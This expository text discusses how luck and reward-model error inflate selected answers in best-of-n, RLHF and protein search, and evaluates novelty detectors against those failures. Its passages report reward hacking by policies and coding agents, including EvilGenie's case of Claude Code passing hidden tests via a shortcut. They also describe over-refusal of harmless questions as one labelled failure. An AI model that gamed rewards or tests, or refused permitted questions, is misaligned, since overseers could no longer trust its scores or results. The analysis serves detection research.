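Rating the same answers again can show how much luck raised the winners' scores. Suppose two people rate every answer independently, so that U₁ = V + X₁ and U₂ = V + X₂, and a program picks the answer with the highest U₁. The second rater's error didn't affect the choice, so it averages zero among the winners, and the average of U₁ − U₂ is how much the first rating overstates them. If the errors have equal variance, the correlation between the two ratings across all answers equals the factor by which high scores should shrink.

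Repeated ratings can also reveal which answers are noisy. In the mixture with 1% very noisy candidates, two independent ratings would differ by more than 4 points for 57% of the noisy candidates but only 0.5% of the rest, even if the noisy ones looked ordinary. A reward model would give the same answer the same score twice, so the second rating has to come from a person or a separately trained model.

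*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies a case where a second measurement is easy to get. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The same instruction would have had a different gap between the two scores with another 16 questions, so nobody could have found the gap by examining the instruction.

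Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average overstatement of the loop's gain. It also reduced the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the resources needed for the loop's own evaluations. But 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang calculate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

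The noise can also be estimated without fresh questions. Hu and Tang used the variation in results from question to question to calculate how much each winner's lead over its rivals should shrink. In one check with 16 questions, the unadjusted leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and the adjusted ones were within 0.6 points of the true values. This adjustment works for a single round of selection, but when a loop reuses the same questions for many rounds, the error builds up and can be measured only with fresh questions.

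*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applied a similar correction to public rankings of AI models. The researchers randomly split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, using one half to pick the top model and the other to check its score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the winner's score on the first half was 1.96 points too high on average. A correction estimated by resampling only the first half reduced the average error to 0.18 points. The improvement varied between benchmarks.

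Berman and colleagues point out that splitting the data leaves less for each step, so the choice of winner is less reliable and the estimate of its value is less precise. Repeating the process with the halves swapped and averaging the two results recovers some of the precision.

As with rescoring by other reward models, a second measurement misses errors it shares with the first. When it does show a drop, a novelty flag can help tell whether the cause was unfamiliar input or luck.

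Knowing about the error doesn't always lead to better choices either. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one that required the winner to beat the current instruction again on a separate half of the questions. With 16 questions, none of these rules reliably gave a better final result than keeping whatever scored best.

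## What novelty detectors have flagged in experiments

Researchers have run novelty detectors on the outputs of best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct search, and the detector was useful in each case. But they didn't report what share of the failures the detectors missed, so it is hard to tell whether most of the failures were unfamiliar inputs.

### A penalty on unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

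In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) adapted a technique for making reinforcement learning agents explore. In the original technique, a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network in situations the agent has already seen. Its predictions tend to be poor in new situations, so the agent gets a bonus wherever the prediction error is large. Yu and colleagues turned this bonus into a penalty, a method they called caution.

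Their fixed network is the first ten layers of the reward model, which convert an answer y into a list of internal features T(y). A smaller network P learned to reproduce these features on up to 5,000 answers that the base policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had written to GSM8K training questions. Nobody had to mark those answers right or wrong. Each new candidate then gets the score

U(y) − λ·‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

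and the program keeps the candidate with the highest result. The reference set is therefore a sample of the base policy's own answers, not the reward model's training data.

The reward model was OASST, which had done worst in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. MATH-500 contains 500 questions from MATH, and BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The small network learned only from GSM8K in all three cases.

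| Questions | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline, though accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak of 82.6%. Someone who already knew the best N for the reward model alone would gain only 1.8 points, rather than 9.6, by using the penalty at N = 512.

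### Were the wrong winners unfamiliar?

Yu and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because the answers selected at larger N are less typical and fall outside the reward model's training distribution. The penalty's success fits that explanation, but it would also fit several others.

On GSM8K, the penalty worked nearly as well alone as with the reward model, and on the two harder sets it worked better alone. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, the best weight for the penalty was 0.8, on a scale where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 means the penalty alone. The reward and the penalty had the same spread, so the penalty presumably counted four times as much. An answer one standard deviation more unusual than its rival would need a reward four standard deviations higher to win, so at this weight the method mostly picks typical answers.

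Picking typical answers can raise accuracy whatever is wrong with the reward model. Suppose the reward model's scores were random and unrelated to the answers. Best-of-n would then be no better than a random draw, but preferring typical answers would still help if they were right more often than average. The improvement would not show whether the reward model's errors were on unfamiliar answers.

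Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt required the model to end with its numerical answer after four hash marks. On a question about laundry, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required ending, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On a question about pet-shop rodents, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the missing format likely caused the laundry answer's high penalty.

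They also remark that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but not all follow the format, and that the penalty at least filters out those that don't. This implies that the automatic checker marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. The BigBench-Hard results suggest the same. Many of its questions are multiple choice, and guessing would get roughly a quarter of them right. Even the 22.1% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve, and 1.7% is so low that the checker probably couldn't parse most of the answers. If so, the detector was partly catching a missing last line, which a simple text search could also have found.

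The penalty worked much better with the reward model's features than with random ones. At N = 512 and a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy was 81.0% when the fixed network had the reward model's weights and 74.9% when it had random weights, compared with 71.2% for no penalty. If the wrong winners had been strange in every respect, random features should have exposed more of them. Perhaps the winners were unusual only in ways the reward model represents, or perhaps random features capture little about text.

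Networks that predicted the features more accurately made worse detectors. Two full-size versions of P had about half the prediction error of the four lightweight ones, but best-of-512 accuracy was 78.4% and 80.2% with the full-size versions, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the lightweight ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers. Whether an answer counts as novel therefore depends partly on how badly the particular network generalizes.

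### A theorem about visible noise

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. They treat each answer as a list of normally distributed features. The proxy weights some directions in this feature space correctly and gives spurious weight to the rest, and the small network has learned only the correctly weighted directions. The proof therefore assumes that all of the proxy's error is in unfamiliar directions, which is relevant to the split between regressional and extremal Goodhart.

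If the two groups of directions are uncorrelated, the error is normal noise independent of true value. This is the standard case of regressional Goodhart, in which true value never falls as N grows. With equal variances, plain best-of-n achieves 71% of the best possible true value at every N. With the right penalty, the share approaches 100% as N grows.

The theorem shows that a novelty detector can reduce regressional error, but only if the luck that raises an answer's score shows up in the answer as movement in a direction that the reference set doesn't cover. The theorem doesn't explain the decline on GSM8K, because there is no decline in its setting.

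### Wrong answers that are as typical as possible

Yu and colleagues don't report what share of the wrong winners had a low penalty. Their appendix plots reward against familiarity for individual GSM8K problems. Some wrong answers in these plots have a high reward and low familiarity, but plots of individual problems don't show the overall rate.

At N = 512, the penalty alone selects the answer with the smallest prediction error among 512 candidates, and 19.7% of its choices on GSM8K were wrong. A detector based on prediction error couldn't flag any of those wrong answers without also flagging the other 511 candidates for the same question. The reward model might not have chosen these answers, so 19.7% isn't the detector's miss rate. But wrong answers that look typical are common, even on easy mathematics.

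### Outliers in a compressed feature space

The evidence from reinforcement learning comes mainly from InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into an internal representation. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first noticed, across 16 datasets, that answers exploiting the reward model were outliers in this representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* later found the same pattern with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

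InfoRM turns an answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and scores the answer using only those numbers. Training rewards it for predicting which of two answers people prefer and penalizes it for retaining other information about the text. The researchers hoped this would make it discard features, such as length, that can correlate with preference without causing it.

To measure how unusual an answer is, they calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the answers that the model wrote before reinforcement learning:

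D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

μ is the average representation of the earlier answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula measures distance from the average relative to how much the earlier answers vary. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 1 among the earlier answers, another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. An answer that differs from the average by 0.5 in only the first number has a distance of 0.5, but one that differs by 0.5 in only the second has a distance of 5. An answer can also be far from the average because it combines two values that are each common but rarely occur together.

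If the earlier representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the share of ordinary answers expected to be that far from the average. When each representation has two numbers, 1% of ordinary answers have D above 3.0. With 128 numbers, the 1% threshold is about 13 and the typical distance is about 11.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* flags every answer beyond the 1% threshold and tracks the flagged share during training. With an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training based on this signal produced a better policy than an ordinary KL penalty, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the answers.

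The 1% false-alarm rate is only nominal. The researchers first removed the more extreme of the earlier answers so that the rest would look closer to normal, then applied a mapping that made the exploiting answers stand out more. The real rate could therefore be well above 1%, and a sudden rise in the flagged share is more informative than its level.

### How the exploiting answers got their label

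The main weakness of the InfoRM evidence is its definition of an exploiting answer. GPT-4 checked each answer for three faults that are fairly easy to notice: severe repetition, refusing a harmless question out of excessive caution, and straying far from the topic. A short, fluent and relevant answer that states something false would count as normal, however much the reward model overrated it.

This labeling leaves out most of the failures that a novelty detector would probably miss. For example, reinforcement learning might produce 100 badly overrated answers, of which 30 are repetitive or off-topic and 70 are fluent but wrong. A detector that flags 28 of the 30 and none of the 70 would catch 93% of the labeled failures but only 28% of all failures.

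Even for the labeled answers, the results are plots of distances and don't include the share of exploiting answers flagged or the share of flags that were correct. Miao and colleagues had a gold model in some of their experiments, but they used GPT-4's labels to identify the overoptimized answers when they tested the detector. Separate results for excessive caution would be especially useful. Refusals are ordinary text when the question is dangerous, so a detector that flagged refusals of harmless questions would be detecting more than strange writing.

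The finding also depends on the representation and the distance measure. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploiting answers, and both InfoRM papers conclude that their detectors shouldn't be used on those features. In a test with one language model and one dataset, exploiting and normal answers overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance in InfoRM's representation, and a measure based on angles was close to zero for nearly all answers.

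Yu and colleagues did get useful results from a standard reward model's features. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments used different optimizers, definitions of failure and measures of novelty. But a detector that works in one set-up may not work in another.

An intervention provides some evidence that doesn't depend on the three faults alone. The researchers subtracted a multiple of D from the reward during training, then asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting policy's answers with those of a policy trained on InfoRM without the penalty. On helpfulness questions, the penalized policy's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the language model. On harmlessness questions, where InfoRM alone had still shown some exploitation, the margin was 15 to 26 points. Keeping answers close to the earlier ones appears to have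 helped most where training had gone wrong, although this rests on the judgment of GPT-4, which had also supplied the labels.

### Viruses designed by search

The best data on failures come from biology, where laboratory measurements replaced a judge's opinion. In *Beyond the training set* (Damani, Brookes and colleagues, 2023), researchers at the company Dyno Therapeutics trained a classifier to tell the surrogate's training sequences from the sequences that a search had designed. If ρ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to "designed", and it sees equal numbers of both kinds, its expected loss at x is proportional to

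−p_train(x)·log(1 − ρ) − p_design(x)·log ρ

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ρ / (1 − ρ) = p_design(x) / p_train(x)

so a well-trained classifier estimates how much more common a sequence is among the designs than in the training data. Damani and colleagues use this ratio as a novelty score. They would prefer 1/p_train alone, since how often the search visits a sequence shouldn't affect the surrogate's error there, but that is much harder to estimate.

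They tested the score on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. The designs varied a stretch of 63 amino acids in the virus's shell. One surrogate predicted whether a virus would assemble properly around its genetic material, and another predicted how well it would deliver that material to cells. Starting from nine sequences, a genetic algorithm raised predicted delivery over 15 rounds, keeping only sequences that the first surrogate predicted would assemble.

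Laboratories usually test only the end products of such a search, but Damani and colleagues measured about 5,000 sequences from every stage. The surrogate's error was small on held-out data from the training distribution but grew dramatically during the search, while predicted delivery kept rising. Most of the late designs didn't assemble into working viruses.

The novelty score rose steadily over the rounds and separated working from failed viruses better than disagreement within an ensemble of surrogates did. This is better evidence for the extremal view than the InfoRM results, because whether a virus failed was judged without regard to what its sequence looked like.

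This evidence doesn't show whether novelty predicts failure among designs from the same round. Later designs were further from the training data and also failed more often, so a score that only tracked the round number would partly separate working viruses from failed ones. The classifier was trained on the same designs it later scored, which would make the round easy to track. Comparing working and failed designs within each round would address this. The researchers also present the separation as histograms and give no miss rate for any threshold.

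### The cost of discarding good unusual answers

People often run a search because they want something unlike what they already have, and a filter that rejects novelty works against that aim. In the protein experiment by Fahlberg and colleagues, for example, rejecting every design with more mutations than the training data would have discarded all the successful designs with five or ten mutations.

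Damani and colleagues estimated this loss for their viruses. They removed all designs with a novelty score above some cutoff, took the 100 remaining designs with the highest predicted delivery, and compared the best of these with the best design in the whole dataset. At several cutoffs the two were equally good, so the filter hadn't removed the best design. With looser cutoffs, more of the 100 were failed designs, and the best of them was worse.

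The cutoff is hard to choose because the researchers could see which cutoffs worked only after measuring every design. They suggest that a cautious designer could instead take a fixed number of designs from each range of novelty scores. This would give some places to likely failures, but it would preserve a chance of finding a good unusual design and show how quickly the surrogate's predictions get worse as novelty increases.

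For language models, Yu and colleagues similarly call the pessimistic sampler of Huang and colleagues overly conservative. The sampler limits every rare answer, regardless of why it is rare, and they object that this holds back better answers that are only slightly unusual. Yu and colleagues' own penalty is more selective because it depends on features that the reward model uses, but at the weight that worked best, it must also reject some good answers.

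Net accuracy isn't enough to tell how many right answers a filter replaces with wrong ones. Suppose a filter flags 20% of winners, 60% of the flagged answers are wrong, and each is replaced by an unflagged answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong, whether or not the original was right. The filter corrects a wrong answer on 8.4% of questions and loses a right one on 2.4%, so accuracy rises by 6 points. The 9.6-point gain on GSM8K could likewise combine many corrections with a fair number of losses, or consist almost entirely of corrections.

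Such losses would be more serious on problems where good answers are rare. If only one in 50 of the base policy's answers to a hard question is right, and it is right because it uses an uncommon method, a strong preference for typical answers would reject it nearly every time. Sampling hundreds of answers would then help little.

### The missing experiment

To find out how many failures are unfamiliar, researchers would have to identify all the failures among the winners before looking at novelty. They could then sort the failures by novelty score and count how many the detector missed.

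*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for finding out when coding agents cheat on programming tasks, examines both false alarms and misses for other kinds of detector. One of its detectors checks an agent's program against tests that the agent couldn't see. Some honest programs failed these tests, so the detector wrongly flagged them. It also missed three cases in which a program by Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests by exploiting a shortcut, without solving the general problem.

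GSM8K would be convenient for doing the same with novelty. The reward model alone should choose the winners, because adding the penalty would change which answers win. A program could check every winner, and it should accept the right number in any format so that missing hash marks don't count as failures. The detector's threshold could be set to flag 1% of unselected answers to the same questions. The experiment would then measure the share of wrong winners that the detector missed and the share of right winners that it flagged.

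With 512 draws, the detector could flag at most 99% of winners at that threshold, so best-of-n itself would hardly limit it. If 28.5% of the winners on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions were wrong, as in the results for the reward model alone, there would be about 376 failures, enough to estimate the share the detector misses to within about five percentage points. Repeating the experiment by Yu and colleagues would already produce the answers, rewards and novelty scores, so counting the missed failures would need no further sampling.
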